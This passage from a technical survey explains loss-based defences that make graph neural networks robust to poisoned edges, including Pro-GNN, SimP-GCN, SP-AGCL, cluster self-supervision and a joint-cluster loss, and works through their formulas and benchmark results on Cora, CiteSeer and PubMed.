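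They did not test any changes to edges, and the loss may work poorly on poisoned graphs because its last term treats every link as genuine. Suppose an attacker links the node with prediction (0.9, 0.1) to one with prediction (0.1, 0.9). The divergence across this false edge is about 1.76, nearly 50 times that of the genuine edge in the example. Training can lower this penalty by pulling the two predictions together, which is what the attacker wants. This problem doesn't arise if the attacker changes the edges only after training, but the loss doesn't prepare the model for those false edges either.

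### Pro-GNN learns the graph together with the classifier

An obvious way to stop trusting the edges is to make them adjustable. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, proposed Pro-GNN, which trains a GCN on a new adjacency matrix $S$ and learns that matrix at the same time. The matrix is symmetric, and its entries can take any value between 0 and 1. With $A$ for the graph that the defender receives, false edges included, the full objective is

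$$\min_{\theta,\,S}\;\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert S\rVert_1+\beta\lVert S\rVert_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top\hat L X\big)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta,S,X).$$

Each term rewards a different property of the learned graph:

- $\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. It rewards staying close to the given graph, because an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed can change only a few edges.
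- $\lVert S\rVert_1$ adds up the entries of $S$ and rewards a sparse graph.
- $\lVert S\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, adds up the singular values of $S$ and rewards a low rank. The rank is low when a few patterns of links describe most nodes, as in a graph made up of communities. Links between communities break these patterns.
- $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)$ measures feature smoothness. It rewards links between nodes with similar features.
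- $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy of a GCN, computed on $S$. It rewards a graph on which the labelled nodes are easy to classify.

Jin and colleagues chose these properties after looking at how Metattack changes a graph. The attack quickly raised the rank of the adjacency matrix, and deleting the edges it had added lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones. It also tended to connect nodes with very different features, which is the pattern Jaccard-GCN relies on.

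The smoothness term is easiest to understand without the correction for degree. It is then

$$\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2,$$

so each edge costs its weight times the squared difference between the features at its two ends. Take three papers and a vocabulary of four words, with features

$$u=(1,1,0,0),\qquad v=(1,1,1,0),\qquad w=(0,0,1,1).$$

Paper $u$ is linked to $v$ and $w$. It differs from $v$ in one word and from $w$ in all four words, so the penalty is 1 for the edge to $v$ and 4 for the edge to $w$. Halving the weight of the edge to $w$ reduces the penalty by 2, whereas halving the weight of the edge to $v$ reduces it by only 0.5.

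Lowering a weight also moves $S$ away from $A$. Reducing an edge from 1 to $s$ adds $2(1-s)^2$ to the closeness term, since every edge fills two entries of the matrix. If these were the only two terms, the best weight for an edge with squared difference $D$ would be

$$s = 1-\frac{\lambda D}{4},$$

or 0 if this is negative. With $\lambda=0.8$, the edge between $u$ and $v$ keeps a weight of 0.8 and the edge between $u$ and $w$ falls to 0.2. The smoothness term thus acts like a soft version of the Jaccard filter. The actual formula divides each node's features by the square root of its degree, which changes the two costs in the example from 1 and 4 to about 1.2 and 3.

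Unlike a filter, Pro-GNN balances feature similarity against the other terms in its loss, so a link between two dissimilar papers can keep a high weight if it fits the community structure or helps classify the labelled nodes.

Training alternates between the graph and the classifier, starting with $S=A$. Each update to $S$ begins with a gradient step on the smooth terms, then subtracts a small amount from every singular value and then from every entry, stopping at zero. The matrix is then made symmetric and clipped to the allowed range. The GCN trains on the new $S$ for a few steps before the next update. Jin and colleagues also tried finishing the graph before training the GCN, which did well under heavy attacks but failed under light ones.

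The method is computationally demanding. Like PGD, it needs a number for every pair of nodes. It also computes a singular value decomposition each time it updates the graph.

In their main experiment, Jin and colleagues poisoned four graphs with Metattack and trained on 10% of the nodes. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora, averaged over ten runs, and includes a version of Pro-GNN without the smoothness term.

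| Edges changed | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | Pro-GNN without smoothness | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 65.7 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 22 points at the largest budget but was half a point less accurate on the clean graph. Feature smoothness contributed little at small budgets. It lowered accuracy slightly at 5% and added about a point or less at 10% and 15%. It made a large difference only at 25%, where it added 13 points. At that budget it added 2.6 points on CiteSeer and almost nothing on PubMed (86.76% against 86.71%).

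Jin and colleagues also tested each term alone. The nuclear norm worked best, but smoothness alone still did much better than an ordinary GCN. Sparsity alone helped only under heavy attacks. Learning the graph from the cross-entropy alone worked better under light attacks than under heavy ones, perhaps because the model can then fit the false edges to its few labels.

Pro-GNN's other loss terms can help even when nodes have no features to compare, as in the blog graph Polblogs. When Metattack changed 5% of the edges in that graph, Pro-GNN without the smoothness term reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the GCN. At 25%, the figures were 63.2% and 49.2%. On the clean graph, however, this version of Pro-GNN scored 2.5 points lower than the GCN.

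In a test with Nettack on CiteSeer, with five changed edges per target, Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 23% and the other defences by 11%. The targets all had more than ten links, so this is weak evidence of how well Pro-GNN protects the typical CiteSeer paper, which has far fewer. None of these attacks was designed against Pro-GNN, but Mujkanovic and colleagues later attacked it with full knowledge of the defence.

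### SimP-GCN adds a graph of similar nodes

The smoothness term in Pro-GNN has a close relative inside the GCN itself. Jin, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Node Similarity Preserving Graph Convolutional Networks*, consider how to smooth a list $f_0$ of values, one per node, by minimising

$$\lVert f-f_0\rVert^2+\tfrac12 f^\top Lf,\qquad L=I-\hat A.$$

The second part is large when linked nodes have different values. At the starting point $f=f_0$, the gradient is $Lf_0$, so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives

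$$f_0-Lf_0=\hat A f_0,$$

which is exactly the GCN's weighted mean over neighbours. Pro-GNN holds the features fixed and adjusts the edges to make the graph smoother. A GCN holds the edges fixed and adjusts the features. If some of the edges are false, this makes dissimilar nodes more alike.

To measure how much similarity a GCN loses, Jin and colleagues linked every Cora paper to the three papers with the most similar words. They then built a second graph in the same way from a trained GCN's representations of the papers. Only 3.15% of the links in the first graph also appeared in the second, but 21.24% of the links in the second graph matched citations. The GCN had preserved more of the citation structure than of the word similarity.

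Their method, SimP-GCN, counters this in two ways, and only one of them is a loss term. The other changes the averaging. SimP-GCN links each node to the 20 nodes with the highest cosine similarity of features, and in every layer mixes this graph with the given one:

$$P=\mathrm{diag}(s)\,\hat A+\big(I-\mathrm{diag}(s)\big)\,\hat A_f+\gamma\,D_K.$$

$\hat A_f$ is the normalised matrix of the feature graph. The vector $s$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each node that sets how much of the node's average comes from the given graph. $D_K$ adjusts the weight on each node's own representation. The network learns both $s$ and $D_K$ from the previous layer's representations.

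The node with two real and four false neighbours had a mean of −0.14. Suppose 18 of its 20 most similar nodes have a score of +1 and the other two have −1, which gives a mean of 0.8. If $s$ is 0.5 for this node, the mixture is about +0.33 and the prediction is correct again, even though SimP-GCN has removed none of the false edges.

The loss then adds a second task:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\big(g(h_i-h_j)-c_{ij}\big)^2.$$

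The cross-entropy term still trains the network to predict the correct classes. The new term trains the first layer to produce representations $h_i$ and $h_j$ from which a linear function $g$ can predict $c_{ij}$, the cosine similarity of the two nodes' original features. The set $T$ pairs each node with its five most similar and five least similar nodes. The dissimilar pairs matter because the feature graph pulls similar nodes together but doesn't keep dissimilar ones apart.

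In the formula as printed, swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of $h_i-h_j$ but leaves the similarity between the two nodes the same. A linear function therefore cannot fit both orders of a pair unless its output does not depend on the difference. Using the absolute difference would solve this.

Jin and colleagues tested SimP-GCN against Metattack on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, with the same split as for Pro-GNN. With 25% of edges changed on Cora, SimP-GCN improved on the GCN by over 20%. This must mean percentage points if the baselines did as well as in the Pro-GNN experiments, because a relative gain of 20% would put SimP-GCN below Jaccard-GCN, which it always beat. SimP-GCN did about as well as Pro-GNN overall and came first on CiteSeer. For each graph, the researchers kept its settings the same at every attack budget, which is realistic because a defender does not know how many edges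 an attacker has changed.

How much of this comes from the loss term is unknown. The paper's ablations cover only clean, heterophilic graphs, where the similarity task contributed little. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points on four graphs, while removing the learned self-weights $D_K$ lowered it by 18 points on one of them, a graph of web pages from Cornell. The feature graph is probably what protects SimP-GCN under attack, but confirming this would require an ablation on a poisoned graph.

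The learned mixture also matters on clean data. When Jin and colleagues simply added the feature graph to the citation graph and trained a GCN on the result, accuracy on Cora fell from 81.3% to 79.1%. With learned weights it rose to 82.8%, and with the feature graph alone it was 67.4%.

### SP-AGCL contrasts the graph with a graph of similar nodes

GraphAT, Pro-GNN and SimP-GCN all use labels to train the network, whereas contrastive learning first trains it without them. It makes two altered copies of the graph, called views, by randomly dropping edges and features. It then trains a GCN to give each node similar representations in both views and to give different nodes different representations. A linear classifier then learns to predict the classes from these representations.

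For node $i$, with representations $z_i$ and $z'_i$ in the two views, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell(z_i,z'_i)=-\log\frac{e^{\theta(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}}{e^{\theta(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}+\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\theta(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}.$$

$\theta$ is the cosine similarity between two representations after a small network transforms them, and $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to that similarity. The sum runs over the representations of other nodes. The loss is low when node $i$ is much more similar to itself in the other view than to any other node.

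One way to make contrastive learning robust is to add an adversarial view, in which an attack has chosen the edge changes that raise the loss most. The model then learns to represent a node in the same way with and without the attack. But according to *Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (In, Yoon and Park, 2023), the model becomes less sensitive to the attack partly by discarding information about the node's own features. The most harmful new edges tend to connect dissimilar nodes with few links, so in the attacked view such a node's representation contains much of its false neighbour's features. Training then pulls the clean representation towards the attacked one.

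They tested the claim with GRACE, a standard contrastive method, on CiteSeer and a co-authorship graph. As in the SimP-GCN study, they compared each node's nearest neighbours by features with its nearest neighbours by representation. Adding the adversarial view to GRACE lowered the overlap between the two sets at every attack budget, but it also raised accuracy. They argue that the model could do better still if it kept the feature similarity.

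Their own method, SP-AGCL, adds a third kind of view to do this:

$$\mathcal L(Z^1,Z^2)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal L(Z^1,Z^{\mathrm{adv}})+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L(Z^1,Z^{\mathrm{kNN}}).$$

Each $\mathcal L$ averages the contrastive loss over all nodes. The term without a coefficient rewards agreement between two randomly altered views, as in GRACE. The $\lambda_1$ term rewards agreement with an adversarial view, and the $\lambda_2$ term rewards agreement with a view that links each node to the nodes with the most similar features. An attacker who changes only the graph's edges cannot alter this last view.

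The adversarial view also hides some of the features that matter most to the loss. It only deletes words, because inserting them would create combinations that do not occur in the data.

The ablation supports the claim about feature similarity, at least under heavy attack. After Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora, accuracy was 50.6% with an adversarial view that changed only edges. Adding the view of similar nodes raised it to 64.7%, while hiding features instead raised it only to 52.0%. Using both raised it to 65.3%. On the clean graph, adding the view of similar nodes raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

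SP-AGCL usually beat other contrastive GCNs, although In and colleagues make the stronger claim that it consistently beat the other methods. On Cora at the 25% budget, it scored 65.0%, compared with 51.3% for GRACE and 52.8% for ARIEL, an earlier method with adversarial training. But the paper also includes a version of GRACE that ignores the edges, and this version is much harder to beat.

### Is the graph still worth using?

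A model that uses only features loses no accuracy when an attacker changes edges, so a defence against structural attacks is useful only if it beats such a model. The Pro-GNN and SP-AGCL experiments both include a features-only model. The SP-AGCL experiments also use the attacked citation graphs and data splits from the Pro-GNN study, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare. The table gives percentage accuracy after Metattack poisoned 25% of the edges.

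| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5 | 56.9 | 75.5 |
| GCN without edges | 62.1 | 63.8 | 84.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 60.8 | 59.9 | 83.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7 | 69.0 | 86.8 |
| GRACE | 51.3 | 61.2 | 71.3 |
| GRACE without edges | 63.2 | 68.0 | 82.4 |
| SP-AGCL | 65.0 | 69.6 | 73.3 |

Jaccard-GCN did worse on all three graphs than a GCN with no edges. Pro-GNN beat that baseline by 7.6, 5.2 and 2.6 points, so it still got some useful information from the poisoned graphs, although far less than its lead over the GCN suggests. SP-AGCL beat its own edge-free baseline by less than two points on Cora and CiteSeer. On PubMed it was 9 points worse, and it trailed the baseline at every perturbation budget of 5% or more.

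Both edge-free models are far less accurate than a GCN on clean Cora, so ignoring the graph is not a general solution. At an attack budget of 5%, SP-AGCL classified 82.2% of Cora papers correctly, while edge-free GRACE classified 63.2% correctly. These defences are most useful when the attacker has changed only a small part of the graph, and a realistic attacker would probably not change more than that.

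### Trust in the features, during training and afterwards

All three later designs assume that the features are informative and that the attacker has not changed them. Jin and colleagues include the second assumption in their definition of the problem that Pro-GNN solves. If the attacker changes a paper's words, Pro-GNN may weaken its genuine links, and SimP-GCN and SP-AGCL may connect it to the wrong papers. GraphAT assumes instead that the features may be changed and the edges are reliable.

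The designs also differ in whether similarity still plays a part once training is over.

| Design | What it trusts | What the trained model uses to predict |
|---|---|---|
| GraphAT | Edges | The given graph |
| Pro-GNN | Features | The learned graph |
| SimP-GCN | Features | The given graph mixed with the feature graph |
| SP-AGCL | Features | The given graph |

In GraphAT and SP-AGCL, similarity affects only the weights. Predictions still come from an ordinary GCN, which averages over false neighbours. This matters most in evasion attacks. On Cora with 25% of edges changed, SP-AGCL scored 65.0% against poisoning but only 57.1% against evasion, below the 63.2% of the edge-free model. Plain GRACE scored about 51% in both cases. SP-AGCL's evasion results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, but the gap between its poisoning and evasion scores would be expected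 if part of its protection comes from fitting the weights to the attacked graph.

SimP-GCN still uses its feature graph when it predicts, so an attacker who changes edges after training can corrupt only the part of each average that comes from the given graph. But that part can be large. On clean Cora, the learned weight on the given citation graph was between 44% and 71% in the first layer and at least 98% in the second.

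Jin and colleagues designed Pro-GNN to defend against poisoning, and it predicts with the graph it learned during training. If edges change after training, the defender must either keep the old graph and miss any genuine new links, or learn a new graph.

SP-AGCL also has an advantage when training labels are wrong, because it learns representations without using labels. In and colleagues gave some CiteSeer training nodes wrong labels and compared SP-AGCL and other contrastive methods with Pro-GNN and SimP-GCN. When 40% or 50% of the labels were wrong, the contrastive methods did better than those two, and SP-AGCL did best. Pro-GNN is more exposed to such errors because wrong labels influence both its classifier and its graph.

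### Later work

The recent paper *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* objects that low-rank smoothness and learned edge weights, like similarity filters, are not explicitly tied to accuracy on new data. This objection partly applies to Pro-GNN. Its cross-entropy term connects the graph to classification, but only on the labelled nodes, and its other terms reward a graph for looking natural whether or not that helps the classifier.

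*Less is More* (2025) simplifies the contrastive approach. Its model, GCN-MLP, contrasts the representations of a GCN with those of an MLP, a plain neural network that uses only the node features. The loss decreases as the two sets of representations agree more. A false edge can distort the GCN's representation of a node but not the MLP's, so the MLP provides a stable reference, much like the view of similar nodes in SP-AGCL but without a nearest-neighbour graph.

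*Less is More* includes a harder test of GCN-MLP than the one used for SP-AGCL. Besides Metattack, it uses white-box versions of PGD and of PRBCD, a variant that saves memory by considering only some of the possible edges at a time. These attacks change edges and features together, with a budget of 15%, so they also affect the information that the MLP relies on. The paper reports that GCN-MLP was more robust than the methods it was compared with, especially against the white-box attacks. Those attacks change the graph only after training on clean data, so the white-box results do not cover poisoning.

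## How can cluster membership be written into the training loss?

The similarity losses compare nodes in pairs or link each node to a few others with similar features, while a cluster includes many more nodes. Some researchers train the model to predict something about a node's cluster as well as its class. Others take the opposite approach and train it to predict the right class regardless of which cluster the node appears to belong to.

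### Clusters as extra targets

You, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Self-Supervision Help Graph Convolutional Networks?*, gave a GCN a second task besides classification. The labels for this task come from the graph itself and need no human annotation, which is why such training is called self-supervision. They tried three tasks:

- *Node clustering.* An algorithm groups the nodes into $K$ clusters with similar features, and the GCN predicts the number of each node's cluster.
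- *Graph partitioning.* An algorithm divides the graph into $K$ parts of roughly equal size with as few edges as possible between them, and the GCN predicts the number of each node's part.
- *Graph completion.* The GCN reconstructs a node's hidden features from those of the nodes around it. This task does not use clusters.

The two tasks share the network's feature extractor $f_\theta$, which covers everything before the final weight matrix. Each task then has a final matrix of its own, $\Theta$ for the classes and $\Theta_{\mathrm{ss}}$ for the extra labels:

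$$Z=f_\theta(X,\hat A)\,\Theta,\qquad Z_{\mathrm{ss}}=f_\theta(X,\hat A)\,\Theta_{\mathrm{ss}},\qquad \mathcal L=\alpha_1\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha_2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ss}}.$$

The cluster numbers are arbitrary and do not stand for topics. They affect classification only through the shared weights, which must give nodes in the same cluster representations that a single matrix can map to the same number. The extra term also covers unlabelled nodes, unlike the cross-entropy on classes. After training, the classifier does not need $\Theta_{\mathrm{ss}}$ or the clusters.

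Training a GCN to predict partitions and classes together works better than training it on partitions first. On PubMed, joint training reached 80.00% accuracy, while learning the partition first reached 79.19%, barely above the 79.10% of an ordinary GCN. You et al. suspect that a shallow GCN loses most of what it learned from the first task when it switches to the second. On clean graphs, partitioning raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Cora and 0.5 on CiteSeer. Clustering by features raised it by 0.6 points on Cora but lowered it slightly on CiteSeer and PubMed.

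To make the model robust, they combined the extra tasks with adversarial training, in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary GCN and use its predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Pick two separate groups of unlabelled nodes at random. Attack every node in one group and leave the other group alone.
3. Compute the clusters or the partition from the perturbed graph.
4. Train a GCN to predict the true labels, the provisional labels and the cluster labels, with a weight for each of the three losses.

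Because of the third step, any edges the attack has changed are used to compute the partition, so the extra labels are not a reliable reference.

After training, You et al. attacked test nodes one at a time with Nettack, using the same attack strength as in training. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Graph | Training | No attack | Edges | Features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
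| Cora | Ordinary GCN | 80.6 | 28.7 | 44.1 | 8.2 |
| Cora | Adversarial | 80.2 | 54.6 | 75.3 | 39.1 |
| Cora | Adversarial + clustering | 80.3 | 55.5 | 76.2 | 41.8 |
| Cora | Adversarial + partitioning | 80.4 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 41.6 |
| Cora | Adversarial + completion | 79.6 | 59.1 | 76.0 | 47.1 |
| CiteSeer | Ordinary GCN | 71.1 | 13.7 | 22.1 | 3.1 |
| CiteSeer | Adversarial | 70.0 | 39.3 | 63.1 | 26.2 |
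| CiteSeer | Adversarial + clustering | 70.1 | 40.3 | 63.7 | 27.0 |
| CiteSeer | Adversarial + partitioning | 70.0 | 41.1 | 64.1 | 28.7 |
| CiteSeer | Adversarial + completion | 70.0 | 40.4 | 63.5 | 27.2 |

Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Against edge attacks on Cora, it added 26 points, and partitioning added another 1.8. These tests don't include a model with a cluster task but no adversarial training, so they can't show whether predicting clusters protects a GCN by itself.

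You et al. conclude that clustering helps more against feature attacks and partitioning helps more against edge attacks. The Cora results narrowly fit this conclusion. Clustering led by 0.4 points under feature attacks, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0, and partitioning led by 0.8 points under edge attacks, with standard deviations of about 3. On CiteSeer, partitioning did better against both. With five runs per setting, the data are too noisy to support a rule about which task suits which attack.

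The reasoning behind the rule is also open to doubt. You et al. argue that clustering prepares the GCN for perturbed features because it trains on them, and that partitioning does the same for edges. But the reverse is equally plausible, because feature clusters, like SP-AGCL's view of similar nodes, stay intact when an attack changes only edges.

### Moving a node to another cluster

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization* that a GNN trained on one graph learns the patterns of that graph's clusters and makes mistakes when the structure changes. Their method, cluster information transfer, moves some nodes into other clusters during training but keeps their labels the same, so that the classifier learns not to rely on cluster membership.

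The clusters are learned along with the classifier. A small network gives every node a share in each of the clusters, collected in a matrix $S$. The network trains on a loss whose main part, leaving aside how the adjacency matrix is normalised, is

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top A S)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top D S)},$$

where $D$ holds the nodes' degrees. If every node belongs fully to one cluster, the fraction is simply the share of edges that stay inside clusters. Putting all nodes into a single cluster would give a perfect score, so a further penalty favours clusters of similar size. This way of finding clusters is a form of spectral clustering.

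Suppose node $i$ belongs to cluster $k$, whose representations have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The method moves it to a randomly chosen cluster $j$ by

$$z_i'=\sigma_j\,\frac{z_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\mu_j.$$

If each node is represented by a single number instead of a vector, a node at 3 in a cluster with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 lies two standard deviations above the mean. Moving it to the same relative position in a cluster with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 changes its value from 3 to 1. The full method also adds random noise to the new cluster's mean and spread. It moves a small share of the nodes, between 2% and 20% in the experiments, once every few rounds of training.

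The classifier has to assign the same class before and after the move, so it learns to depend more on the node's position within the cluster and less on the cluster itself. This should help when false edges make a node look like a member of the wrong cluster, but the classifier also learns to ignore clusters that the attack has left intact.

Xia and colleagues trained on clean graphs and tested on versions with randomly added or deleted edges. When they increased Cora's edges by 75%, the method raised a GCN's accuracy from 72.4% to 74.4%. When they deleted half of the edges, the method made almost no difference (77.3% and 77.5%). Random edges do much less harm than edges chosen by an attack, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform against Nettack or Metattack.

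### Rebuilding the graph from clusters

*Learning Robust Graph Neural Networks with Limited Supervision* (Alchihabi and Guo, 2023) uses the same kind of learned clusters to build a second graph. An ordinary GNN first computes a representation of each node from the given graph. A small network turns each representation into a row of shares, one for each cluster, with ten clusters for every class. The method then links two nodes if their rows have a correlation of at least 0.7, and weights the link by that correlation. A GCN runs on this new graph, and the whole system trains on the sum of the GNN's cross-entropy, the GCN's cross-entropy and the clustering loss.

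Two nodes can therefore be linked because they are similar or because they are in the same densely connected region. Unlike the feature graph in SimP-GCN, the new graph depends on learned representations and the given edges, so false edges can influence it.

The method recovered some of the accuracy lost to random damage. With 90% of the edges deleted, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 60.1% to 64.1% on Cora and from 55.7% to 60.6% on CiteSeer. It also did better than Jaccard-GCN and Pro-GNN when edges were missing, though Jaccard-GCN is a weak baseline for this test because it cannot restore edges.

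The gains looked larger when Alchihabi and Guo added 10,000 random edges, nearly twice Cora's original number. The method raised accuracy from 63.3% to 70.5% on Cora and from 48.9% to 63.6% on CiteSeer. In this experiment, however, they first removed edges between nodes with dissimilar features, much as Jaccard-GCN does. Random edges mostly join unrelated papers, so this filter may account for a large part of the gain. With only 2,000 added edges, the method was slightly worse than a plain GCN on Cora.

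An ablation separates the effect of the clustering loss from that of the rebuilt graph. With two labelled papers per class on an undamaged Cora, the full method reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for a plain GCN. Adding only the clustering loss to the GCN gave 63.1%, so the whole gain came from the rebuilt graph. On CiteSeer with 90% of the edges deleted, however, the clustering loss alone raised accuracy from 55.7% to 60.1%, close to the full method's 60.6%. Alchihabi and Guo conclude from the experiment with few labels that the clustering loss cannot help on its own, but this seems too strong for badly damaged graphs.

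### The joint-cluster loss

Miao and colleagues use clusters to relax the assumption that a graph's labels are independent of one another. Dropping the assumption altogether would require a probability for every combination of training labels. Cora, with seven topics and 140 labelled papers, has $7^{140}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{118}$. They reduce this to a manageable number in two steps.

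They first divide the graph into $M$ clusters $\mathcal C_1,\dots,\mathcal C_M$ and assume that only labels in the same cluster depend on one another, once the representations are known:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L\mid z_1,\dots,z_L)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}p\big(\{y_i\}_{i\in\mathcal C_m}\mid\{z_i\}_{i\in\mathcal C_m}\big).$$

The independence assumption now applies to clusters instead of single nodes. It is more plausible for clusters if few edges run between them, which is the reason for using METIS, an algorithm that divides a graph into parts and keeps as many edges as possible inside them. METIS cut 368 of Cora's 5,278 edges (7%), 3% of CiteSeer's and 7% of PubMed's. Clustering nodes by their features with the standard algorithm k-means cut 46% of Cora's edges. Cutting few edges doesn't prove that clusters are independent, because two clusters can still cover related topics.

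Even one cluster has too many combinations. With five clusters, the number behind the main Cora result, each contains about 540 papers, 28 of them labelled on average. Miao and colleagues therefore pair each labelled node with a summary of its cluster and replace the cluster's joint probability with

$$\prod_{i\in\mathcal C_m}p(y_i,\bar y_m\mid z_i,\bar z_m),$$

where $\bar y_m$ and $\bar z_m$ summarise the cluster's labels and representations. This replacement does not follow from the independence assumption. The summary $\bar y_m$ already includes the node's own label, and it appears again in the factor for every other labelled node of the cluster. The product is therefore no longer the probability of the training labels, and the loss has to be judged by how well it works.

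Training goes as follows:

1. METIS partitions the graph once, before training begins.
2. The cluster label $\bar y_m$ is the average of the one-hot labels of the cluster's labelled nodes. (A one-hot label has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.) If one labelled paper belongs to class 1 and four belong to class 2, the cluster label is (0.2, 0.8).
3. At each training step, a GCN or another encoder computes a representation $z_i$ for every node. The cluster representation $\bar z_m$ is the mean over the cluster's labelled nodes.
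4. The classifier $g_\phi$ receives $z_i$ and $\bar z_m$ joined end to end. With $c$ classes, it returns a $c\times c$ matrix of probabilities that add up to 1.

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of this matrix has a simple interpretation. It is the probability that the node belongs to class $a$ and that a labelled node drawn at random from its cluster belongs to class $b$. The target for the matrix is the product $y_i\bar y_m^\top$, in which the row of the node's true class contains the cluster label and all other rows are zero. For a node of class 2 in the example cluster, the target is

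$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The joint-cluster loss is the cross-entropy between targets and outputs, computed twice for each labelled node:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{JC}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big\{(y_i\bar y_m^\top)\cdot\log g_\phi\big([z_i,\bar z_m]\big)+(\bar y_m y_i^\top)\cdot\log g_\phi\big([\bar z_m,z_i]\big)\Big\}.$$

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. The second half of the formula swaps the node and the cluster in the input and transposes the target matrix. Miao and colleagues include this half so that the classifier handles the pair symmetrically.

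To classify a node, the model adds up each row of the output:

$$p(y_i=a)\approx\sum_{b=1}^{c}P_{ab},\qquad P=g_\phi\big([z_i,\bar z_m]\big).$$

If the output is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.10\\0.20&0.65\end{pmatrix},$$

the rows add up to 0.15 and 0.85, and the model predicts class 2.

A test node has no label, but it belongs to a cluster, and the mean of that cluster's labelled nodes is used in its prediction. In the extra tasks of You and colleagues, by contrast, clusters affect only the weights. In the small example with four false neighbours, a classifier that gave equal weight to the node's mean (−0.14) and its cluster's mean (0.76) would get +0.31 and predict the right class. In practice, an attack can affect both the cluster's representation, which also passes through the GCN, and the clusters themselves, because METIS partitions whatever graph the defender has.

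The method doesn't depend on the encoder. Miao and colleagues also use it with a plain neural network that takes only features as input, so the edges can affect a prediction only through the clusters.

The design has other limits. The formulas can't summarise a cluster without labelled nodes, so a graph with few labels can't have very many clusters. The output also grows with the square of the number of classes, from 9 entries on PubMed to 49 on Cora and 1,600 on ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 classes. On the largest graphs, where training uses small batches of nodes, Miao and colleagues assign nodes to clusters at random. These clusters aren't communities, so the argument about cut edges doesn't apply to them.

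On small graphs, the method adds little time or memory. METIS took less than five seconds, and the loss increased a GCN's memory use by at most 4%. A training step on Cora took 0.004 seconds instead of 0.002. A step took 0.389 seconds with CGNF, an earlier method that models how the labels of connected nodes depend on each other.

### What the loss rewards

Miao and colleagues present the loss as a way to learn a joint distribution. Its formula can also be split into two familiar parts, but this split is not a result from their paper.

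Take a labelled node with true class $t$, write $q=\bar y_m$ for its cluster label, and let $P$ be the model's output for the node followed by its cluster. Only row $t$ of the target is non-zero, so the node's term in the first half of the loss is

$$\ell=-\sum_{b}q_b\ln P_{tb}.$$

Let $r_t=\sum_b P_{tb}$ be the sum of that row. This is the probability that the model gives the true class when it makes a prediction. Each entry of the row is then $r_t$ multiplied by $P_{tb}/r_t$, the predicted probability of cluster class $b$ given that the node belongs to class $t$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the entries of $q$ add up to 1, so

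$$\ell=\underbrace{-\ln r_t}_{\text{class term}}\;\underbrace{-\sum_b q_b\ln\frac{P_{tb}}{r_t}}_{\text{cluster term}}.$$

The class term is the ordinary cross-entropy for the node's class. The cluster term is the cross-entropy between the cluster label and the model's prediction of that label given the true class.

The numbers above confirm this. With true class 2 and cluster label (0.2, 0.8), the formula for the loss gives

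$$-0.2\ln 0.20-0.8\ln 0.65=0.322+0.345=0.667.$$

The row for class 2 adds up to 0.85, so the class term is $-\ln 0.85=0.163$. Dividing the row by 0.85 gives (0.235, 0.765), and the cluster term is $-0.2\ln 0.235-0.8\ln 0.765=0.504$. The two terms add up to 0.667.

The cluster term can't fall to zero when the cluster contains several classes. Its minimum is the entropy of the cluster label, here 0.500, which the model reaches by predicting (0.2, 0.8). The example output is very close to that prediction, so almost all of the remaining loss comes from the class term.

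The other half of the loss, which swaps node and cluster, splits the same way, with columns instead of rows. So each labelled node contributes two ordinary cross-entropy terms for its class and two terms for its cluster.

### Does the loss make predictions more cautious?

To explain why the method works, Miao and colleagues use the same cluster label, (0.2, 0.8), and two nodes of class 2. (The second target matrix in their example has its values in the row for class 1, which looks like a misprint.) Each entry of the target is well below 1, and some of the probability lies off the diagonal, where the node's class and the cluster's class differ. They argue that training on such targets makes the output smoother, prevents overfitting and leads to a "cautious class decision" once the rows are summed.

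The derivation contradicts part of this. The off-diagonal 0.2 is in the column for class 1 but the row for class 2, so summing each row counts it toward the node's true class. The node's own target is still (0, 1), and the loss continues to fall as $r_t$ approaches 1, as it does with ordinary cross-entropy.

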